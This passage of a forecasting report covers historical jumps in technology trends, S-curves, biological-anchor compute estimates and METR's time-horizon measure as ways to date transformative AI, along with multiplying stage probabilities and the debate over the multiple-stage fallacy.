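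They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine's performance stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later a new model reached 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump substantial if it was at least 10 years and large if it was at least 100. They called it "robust" if a researcher, judging by eye, found the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure unmistakable.

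Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one substantial jump and 15 had a large one. Altogether 63 events produced jumps, but only ten produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 |
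| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | About 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
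| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The size of a jump depends on the shape of the earlier trend. Ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a projection of that pattern.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained a large and robust jump. This figure is weak evidence about technology in general because the trends were already promising candidates, as a comment under *a prior for technological discontinuities* explains. AI Impacts treats its rates as a loose upper bound for the same reason. The average trend had about 0.001 large robust jumps a year. At that rate, a single measure has about a 7 percent chance of at least one in the 74 years to 2100.

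A jump in a technical trend may matter very little to society, because an engineer who is willing to sacrifice everything else can push one feature far beyond its trend. The *Great Eastern*, a huge steamship, lost money for years, and the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as size, than in other measures (4.6 per trend against 0.7). Important inventions may also produce no large jump. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was at most a moderate jump in the cotton a worker could process, and deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling steeply before penicillin could have made much difference.

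Some jumps could also have been predicted by watching a different trend. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as a record-breaking ocean liner a few years later, but it could not fly far. Aircraft then gradually became faster and flew farther. By 1919, when one could cross the Atlantic without stopping, aircraft were about four times as fast as ships, so the transatlantic speed record jumped to reflect all those years of progress at once.

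The intercontinental missile is a similar case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Grace points out that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted a jump in crossing speed when rockets reached that threshold. A forecaster who sees no progress on the measure being forecast should check whether something it depends on is approaching a threshold.

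Other jumps came from new science. Physicists had thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and within two years researchers had found other ceramics that did so at about 125 kelvin. Nobody could have predicted this jump from the earlier temperature records. The forecaster in this section's opening example still kept a 10 percent credence after finding no trend, and such discoveries are a good reason not to go much lower.

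A jump may also signal faster progress afterwards. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds up, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should stop relying on the old rate.

### S-curves and hidden ceilings

Trends can also end. The performance of a technology often follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levelling off near a ceiling. The standard formula is the logistic curve, on which the percentage growth rate falls as performance *P* approaches its ceiling *L*:

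growth rate = k × (1 − P/L)

When *P* is much smaller than *L*, the term in brackets is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential at rate *k*. A technology with a ceiling 100 times above its present level grows at 99 percent of *k*, and one with a ceiling 10,000 times above it grows at 99.99 percent. That difference is too small to detect with any realistic set of measurements, even though the second technology has about 100 times as much room to grow.

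A technology can be close to its ceiling without the data showing it. If a technology starts out improving by 10 percent a year, with the same noise as solar panels, its growth rate will have fallen to 6.7 percent by the time it reaches a third of its ceiling. That is a drop of 3.3 percentage points. With 20 years of data, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.15/√20, or about 3.4 points, so the slowdown is no larger than ordinary noise. A 20-year average would show even less of the slowdown because it includes the faster early years. A forecaster could therefore project another thousandfold improvement when only a threefold improvement was left.

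The pyramids are an extreme example of a trend that stopped. Over about a century, five pyramids in a row broke the height record, raising it from 13 metres to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. In the 1860s, the trend in ship sizes seemed to lead to infinite size within a decade, but the *Great Eastern* then remained the largest ship ever built for about forty years.

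A ceiling may apply only to one method. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* makes this point about computer chips. The techniques behind Moore's law have reached their limits many times, and each time the industry found new ones. The long exponential trend is then a chain of S-curves, each starting before the last one flattens. This is a fair reason to expect trends to outlast their current methods, especially where many well-funded groups are looking for replacements. But it is weaker than it sounds, because computer chips are famous because the industry found a replacement every time. Experts can be wrong about a ceiling, as with the superconductors, but a real one can last for millennia, as with the pyramids.

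Forecasters can sometimes find the limits to a technology's improvement by analyzing its components, without waiting for progress to slow. Farmer and Lafond do this for electricity from coal. Fuel makes up about 40 percent of the cost, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Even if power stations and everything else besides fuel became free, the electricity would still cost 40 percent as much as it does now. Power stations turn about a third of the coal's energy into electricity, and even doubling that to two thirds would only halve the fuel cost.

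When the forecaster can't calculate a ceiling, she has to estimate the probability that one will stop the trend. In the earlier example, a component had an 84 percent chance of becoming 100 times cheaper by the end of 2100 if its trend continued. If she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that some limit will stop it short of that, the probability falls to at most 50 percent. More years of price data would refine the 84 percent estimate but barely help with the 40 percent one, which depends on physics, materials and the parts that have not been getting cheaper.

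## From a measured trend to a transformative capability

Nobody knows what level of any AI measure would be enough for a transformation, whereas the water in Karnofsky's pan has a known boiling point. He says it would be convenient if AI systems steadily passed school exams in order, from fourth grade to a doctorate, over several decades. Actual progress has been less orderly, and a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before software could reliably tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog. Karnofsky also imagines AI that can first do anything a person can do in one second, then anything a person can do in ten seconds, and so on. Researchers now measure something very like this progression, but he thinks even that would be confusing to forecast from.

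### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to set a threshold is a report that Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. She measured AI systems by the computation used to train them, and estimated how much a transformative system would need by comparing it with living things. Karnofsky called this the forecast he found most informative. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her numbers were still "very much in flux".

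Cotra first estimated how much computation would be needed with the algorithms of 2020. Two of her comparisons, with a brain's first thirty years and with all of animal evolution, also appear in Davidson's priors. She estimated that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or roughly 10^24 in thirty years, and that evolution took perhaps 10^41. Since the requirement could lie almost anywhere between these figures, she spread 90 percent of her credence over six "anchors". She kept the other 10 percent for the possibility that all six were much too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

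| Anchor | What training is assumed to require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computation as a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
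| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | About as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | 10% |

She then estimated how large a training run developers could afford each year. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest run would grow quickly until it reached about 1 percent of the biggest economy's annual output, then grow only as fast as that economy. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability she assigned to it needing no more computation than the largest run developers could afford that year. She arrived at a 10 percent chance by 2031 and a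 50 percent chance by 2052, according to *Ajeya Cotra*, a wiki page that collects passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten.

As a simplified example, suppose training needs 10^33 operations and the largest run in 2020 performs 10^24. The gap is a factor of a billion, or about 30 doublings. Cheaper hardware contributes 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms about 0.33, and increased spending another 0.5 if budgets double every two years. At 1.23 doublings a year, the gap closes in 24 years, in 2044. If training needs a thousand times more computation than that, the gap closes only 8 years later, or 13 years later if budgets are by then growing no faster than the economy. Anchors that differ by a factor of 10^17 can therefore still produce a forecast that fits within a century.

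Mistakes about the rates can matter more than mistakes about the anchors. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, better algorithms add 1.58 doublings a year instead of 0.33, and the same gap closes in 12 years.

Critics mostly attacked the anchors. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the computation a brain or evolution uses is very weak evidence of how much an engineered system needs, because the two use computation in such different ways. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in the 1980s and arrived at a date of 2010. Yudkowsky thought transformative AI might come sooner than Cotra's dates. A separate criticism, on the wiki page, is that the model is explicit but people choose and defend each of its inputs by intuition.

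In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had lowered her threshold. She now thought that AI that could automate AI research might be enough to bring about the rest of the transformation. Revising the threshold like this can change a forecast by a decade even when the forecaster has learned nothing new about the trend.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring AI ability by the length of tasks, which is easier to picture than computation. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time.

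To find the horizon, the researchers fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. It can be written as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, which implies that *β* is about 0.8. If the curve held at high reliability, GPT-5 would have a 99 percent horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short.

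METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it to be how long an AI system can work unattended. The systems usually finish much faster than people do. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

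The people METR timed were skilled, but they came to each task with little background, like new hires. Someone who already knows a project may need far less time for the same task. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score.

OpenAI's GPT-4 had a horizon of a few minutes in 2023. Kwa and colleagues put its successor o3 at around 110 minutes in 2025. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

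### How fast the horizon doubles

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the pace may have increased to one doubling every four months in 2024. Later estimates depend on the starting year and the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days with an enlarged set of tasks, compared with 165 days with the old set. For the same models, the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, starts the trend in 2024 and finds a doubling about every three and a half months.

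*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as two people usually differ, every horizon would be multiplied or divided by 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that would shift any projected date by about five months. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would also affect the doubling time.

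A more awkward problem is that some doublings may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon passed through this easier range after GPT-4, so a trend line that starts in 2023 probably overstates how fast models will progress to longer tasks.

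Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks the problem applies to every measure of AI. To say that progress is speeding up, a forecaster needs a scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does on a thermometer. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. Scores can usually rank models, but they can't show how much better one is than another. A forecaster who knew that a particular horizon was enough could still use a trend to estimate when AI will reach it. But without such a scale, it is risky to assume that the next doubling will take as long as the last.

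### What length of task would be enough

Suppose a system becomes transformative once it can do a task that takes a person a month, or 167 working hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. Getting to a work-year, or 2,000 hours, takes about 7. The table gives the time each would take, counting from May 2026.

| Doubling time | To one work-month | To one work-year |
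|---|---|---|
| 7 months (since 2019) | 24 months | 49 months |
| 165 days (since 2023, old tasks) | 18 months | 38 months |
| 131 days (since 2023, new tasks) | 15 months | 30 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 3.5 months (since 2024) | 12 months | 24 months |

Setting the threshold at a month of work rather than a year changes the forecast about as much as assuming a four-month doubling time rather than a seven-month one. The trend could reach a work-month in the summer of 2027 and a work-year in the summer of 2030, and people who accept the same chart can defend either date.

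The threshold also depends on the required reliability. A 50 percent success rate may be enough when failures do little harm and are easy to spot, as when a programmer runs a test and throws away bad code. Lewis notes that any success rate at all in making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative. But a company that wants to leave a month's work unchecked needs a much higher success rate. Claude Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon was about 4 hours, two doublings below its 50 percent horizon. From 4 hours, reaching a work-month would take 22 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 38 months if it doubles every seven.

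A forecaster who doesn't know the threshold can divide her probability among several. Suppose she gives 25 percent each to a work-month, a work-year and a hundred work-years, and 25 percent to the possibility that no length of task on this kind of test is enough. If the trend continues with a four-month doubling time, the horizon passes all three lengths before the end of 2030, so her probability of a transformative capability by then is 75 percent. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon doesn't reach a hundred work-years until 2034, so her probability for 2030 drops to 50 percent.

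For 2100, however, her estimate is 75 percent at either speed. At a seven-month doubling time, even a task of a million work-years would be less than 16 years away. Nobody should believe such an extrapolation, but it shows that the doubling time, which people argue about most, hardly affects a forecast for the whole century. That forecast depends on whether the trend lasts and on the 25 percent chance she gave that no task length is enough.

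### Where the measurements stop

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind its May figure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks that determined the original horizons took people 8 hours or less. When a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, there are hardly any failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to one half. "At least 16 hours" is therefore consistent with a horizon of 20 hours or 60, a difference of more than six months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

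The trend becomes hardest to measure as it approaches the task lengths that might matter, because longer tasks are expensive to make. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. For tasks that take a work-year, the same design would require 200,000 hours, or a year's work from a hundred people, and AI systems would have improved by the time they finished.

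METR extended its tasks in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an account of the update in *MIT Technology Review*. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

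Tests with a fixed list of questions have a firmer upper limit on what they can measure. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, saturated in 14 months, as the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch corrected the set between those dates and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but corrections could hardly explain so large a rise.

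A score of 90 percent on Tier 4 did not mark the arrival of transformative AI, since the world economy is still growing at its usual rate. A forecaster in 2025 might reasonably have chosen that score as the sign, and better data on the trend would not have prevented her mistake, because the error was in the choice of threshold.

### From test scores to finished work

Programming is the best place to look for a link between test scores and economic effects, because software developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

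One explanation is a bottleneck like the one in Davidson's cheese sandwich. Suppose coding takes a share *s* of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

1/(1 − s + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when *s* is about 0.36. On that assumption, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56 percent unless AI also sped up testing, design and deciding what to build. The true share may be quite different, because 180 percent is the top of a range and some of the extra code may be worth little. Even so, a forecast of releases based on coding activity would have been far too high.

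AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research, which is closer to what matters for a transformation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by the kind of work, from 79 percent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 25 percent for those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

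A curve like METR's drawn through the two October figures crosses 50 percent at a little over two hours. Five months earlier, METR had estimated a model's horizon at 16 hours or more, at least seven times as long as this horizon on real research. The true gap may be smaller, because OpenAI's staff know their projects better than METR's contractors knew theirs, so a "two-hour task" at OpenAI may involve more work than one of METR's.

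Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on tasks its own staff do (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

These gaps fit Cunningham and colleagues' expectation that AI will improve fastest where results are easy to check. Benchmark designers also prefer such tasks, because they are cheap to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much. A benchmark made of easily checked tasks will tend to overstate progress on other work. Gains on it may still indicate some progress there, since OpenAI's agents did improve on real research, but a forecaster has to adjust those gains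 downward before comparing them with a threshold.

### AI 2027 and its pace

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario that dates each step from benchmark progress to transformative AI. In it, AI systems at a leading American company overtake human programmers early in 2027. They then take over AI research, which speeds up further, and by the end of the year they are far more capable than people at everything. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

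The scenario gives dates, so readers can check it against events. In August 2025 tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that a curve published with the scenario reached 4 hours by the end of that year, and took the shortfall as strong evidence against the model behind it. Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours a few months into 2026. On this measure the scenario was a few months too early, and the commenter dismissed it too quickly.

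Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantities it could measure was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. If that pace had continued, events the scenario set for the end of 2027 would have slipped to about mid-2029. By November Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had changed his mind. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the intelligence explosion seems to be coming in 2027 after all. Cotra, now at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

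Both spoke shortly after METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but consider that figure very uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reads the result as several months ahead of the scenario.

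The finding deserves less weight than the reaction to it suggests. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. It also acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Even thezvi, who expects rapid progress, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that full automation of AI research in 2027 is less likely than not.

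*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, makes the most detailed case against the scenario. Naam compares benchmark projections with what Google and OpenAI report about the AI systems they use internally. He finds that, at 80 percent reliability, the systems can handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Projections from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and the original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too high. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than either projection, so the gap is widening.

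Naam is right that the benchmark horizon is a poor estimate of what AI can do unsupervised in a real research group. His claim about growth is less secure, because it depends on measuring at 80 percent reliability. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. At these lower success rates, the length of tasks they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. The agents seem to be improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones.

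A large gap also takes less time to close than it seems to, as Naam acknowledges, because a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. From 16 minutes in October 2026, the real-work horizon needs 9.3 doublings to reach a work-month at 80 percent reliability. It would get there in late 2029 if it doubled every four months, and in early 2036 if it doubled once a year. Another doubling of METR's horizon would do little to show which rate is closer to the truth, since people on both sides expect one. A year of OpenAI's figures at 80 percent reliability would be much stronger evidence.

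## The probability that a path is completed

Even AI systems that could do a month of real research unaided would not be enough to transform society. Someone would still have to pay for the machines, customers would have to want them, and governments would have to allow them. The probability that a path is completed depends on all of these steps, so a forecaster has to estimate even the steps for which there is no graph.

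### Multiplying the steps

Consider a path of five steps that have to come in order. The forecaster thinks each step has an 80 percent chance of being achievable if people have achieved all the earlier ones. Out of 100 possible futures, 80 get past the first step. Eighty percent of those, or 64, get past the second, and then 51, 41 and 33 get past the rest. The path therefore has a 33 percent chance of eventually leading to the technology.

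The calculation uses the ordinary rule for two events, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where the bar means "given". Applying it repeatedly to steps S₁ to S₅ gives

P(all five) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × P(S₄ | S₁, S₂, S₃) × P(S₅ | S₁, S₂, S₃, S₄)

The rule is exact however strongly the steps affect one another, as long as each probability is conditional on the success of the earlier steps.

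### Adding the deadline

The probability that a path is completed by 2100 also depends on how long the steps take. Suppose each achievable step takes an exponentially distributed time that averages 15 years, and work on it starts when the previous step is complete. An exponential distribution means that an unfinished step has the same chance of being finished in the next year, however long the work has already taken. Many steps finish quickly and a few take decades.

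With steps like these, the number that researchers could get through in a fixed period follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting events that occur at a steady average rate. In the 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100, the average is 74/15, or 4.93 steps. The chance that they get through fewer than five is

e^(−4.93) × (1 + 4.93 + 4.93²/2 + 4.93³/6 + 4.93⁴/24) ≈ 0.45

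So if all five steps are achievable, there is a 55 percent chance that researchers finish them in time, and

completion probability = P(all achievable) × P(finished in time, if achievable) = 0.33 × 0.55 ≈ 0.18

The table shows how much the 18 percent depends on the deadline and the assumed pace.

| Average time per step | Complete by 2050 | Complete by 2100 | Complete eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
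| 10 years | 3% | 28% | 33% |
| 15 years | 0.8% | 18% | 33% |
| 20 years | 0.3% | 10% | 33% |

The spread of possible times matters too. If every step took exactly 15 years, the path would take 75 years and miss the deadline by one year. Whether the steps must be done one after another matters even more. If five teams could work on the five steps at once, the path would have a 32 percent chance of being complete by 2100, because nearly every achievable step would be finished by then.

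If researchers complete the first step on schedule, at the end of 2041, the probability of completing the path by 2100 rises only from 18 to 23 percent. This removes one source of doubt, but 15 of the 74 years have passed by then.

### Steps outside engineering

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies this method to AI that can do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less and is in use on a large scale. That is close to what this report calls transformation, and much harder to achieve than a capable system in a laboratory. Each figure in the paper's table is conditional on the steps above it having succeeded.

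| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI systems can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
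| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

The last five steps have little to do with engineering. Together they have a 38 percent chance of going well by 2043 and a 72 percent chance by 2100, so including them cuts the 2043 forecast by almost two thirds.

Money and demand affect the probability through running costs and the growth in production. Few customers will pay more for a machine's work than for a person's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think investors could easily pay for the factories if the AI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips), but would be unlikely to pay for enough to make a billion, especially if unsure of a return. Institutions can also be slow to adopt something that works. The business case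 for video meetings was much the same in 2019 as in 2023, but companies only reconsidered how they worked because of the pandemic.

War, pandemics and depressions usually delay a technology without ruling it out, so their importance depends on how close the deadline is. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40 percent chance of a severe conflict by 2042, mostly because of Taiwan, whose factories make the majority of the most advanced chips. They gave such a war a 75 percent chance of delaying the technology past the deadline. Multiplying the two gives a 30 percent chance of derailment by war, so the table lists a 70 percent chance of avoiding it.

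The five-step example shows the same pattern. A ten-year halt at the start reduces the probability for 2100 from 18 to 14 percent, but it cuts the probability for 2050 from 0.8 to 0.1 percent. A forecaster should check that she hasn't counted such a halt already. If she took her 15-year average from past projects, it may include the years they lost to wars and recessions.

The list of steps has to match the event, so it should include demand and adoption when the event is transformation, but not when the event is only that a machine exists.

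### Silver's forecast for Trump

The best-known failure of this method is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each one. Multiplying six 50 percent chances gives 1.6 percent, which rounds to Silver's forecast of 2 percent.

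By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied that Trump then had a 25 percent chance of passing the last two. But prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put his chance at 75 percent, and he went on to win the nomination.

One surprising result does not prove that 2 percent was too low. Silver could have reached the same 2 percent, and agreed with the later markets, by giving Trump about a 40 percent chance at each of the first four stages and 75 percent for the last two together. Arbital finds the clearer mistake in the later stages, since a candidate who has already got through the first four is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. The comparison with the markets is a little unfair to Silver, though, because by March traders also had months of polls that he could not have seen.

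Yudkowsky called this pattern of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who use it multiply unconditional probabilities, judging each stage as if they had learned nothing from the earlier ones. He adds that even people who know to use conditional probabilities update too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their minds much less than watching him do it.

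In the five-step example, suppose the forecaster gives even odds to the field being easy, with a 95 percent chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 65 percent chance. Her estimate for the first step is still 80 percent. But each success is evidence that the field is easy, so she should raise her estimates for the later steps to 83, 85, 88 and 90 percent. The whole path then has a 44 percent chance of eventual success, and a 24 percent chance of success by 2100. If she used 80 percent for every step, she would get 33 and 18 percent.

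Yudkowsky's third criticism is that people leave out alternative routes. Trump avoided the sixth stage, a possible fight at the party convention, by collecting enough delegates beforehand. A related mistake is to consider only one candidate for each step. *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk* makes this criticism of an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of several premises to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. According to the review, readers tend to ask whether one particular system would take control and don't properly account for the number of developers. For a new technology, the forecaster should ask whether any of the companies working on a step will finish it.

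Yudkowsky also thinks people avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more steps. If the forecaster splits each of her five steps in half, she has to give each half about 89 percent to stay consistent, since 0.89 squared is roughly 0.8. If she feels more comfortable with 85 percent, her estimate of success falls from 33 to 20 percent, though nothing about the technology has changed. He concludes that forecasters should give up the method.

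Silver's own explanation was different. In a May 2016 review of his mistake, which Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* summarises, he mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model, which had left him relying on educated guesses. He also thought he had learned too much from an earlier case. Four years before, he had criticised experts for dismissing another Republican outsider, Herman Cain, who dropped out of the race a month later.

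According to a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion thread, he thought 2 or 5 percent was too low, but 10 or 15 percent would have been entirely appropriate. He could have kept his method and reached a forecast he was happy with by raising the probability of each of the six stages from 50 to 70 percent, which gives 12 percent overall. The change is small enough that few readers would have objected to either 50 or 70 percent for a stage.

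### The case for multiplying anyway

These criticisms concern the probabilities people multiply and the paths they leave out, not the multiplication rule, which is a theorem.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defends the method against Yudkowsky, who had used one of Kaufman's posts as an example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics would work for Kaufman, meaning that he would be frozen after death and later revived. He points out that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and could find only one serious route to revival. He also admits that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully account for what you would learn from them, which he sees as a reason to trust such forecasts less.

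Kaufman argues that listing the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go more smoothly than they do. He adds that businesses often estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, choosing a product and paying for it. He thinks they do much better by estimating each step and multiplying than by guessing the total. This is good evidence that multiplying works when the inputs are good. But a business can measure each rate on thousands of customers, whereas most steps towards a new technology happen only once.

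Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* reports that experienced forecasters usually break a complicated question into smaller ones. There is much less evidence that this makes them more accurate. niplav (2024) looked for studies and relied mainly on a 2006 review, which found that few researchers had compared forecasts made this way with forecasts of the whole question. The successful examples mostly involved quantities that change over time, split into parts such as a trend and a seasonal pattern. The review also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy if the smaller judgements are less familiar than the original one.

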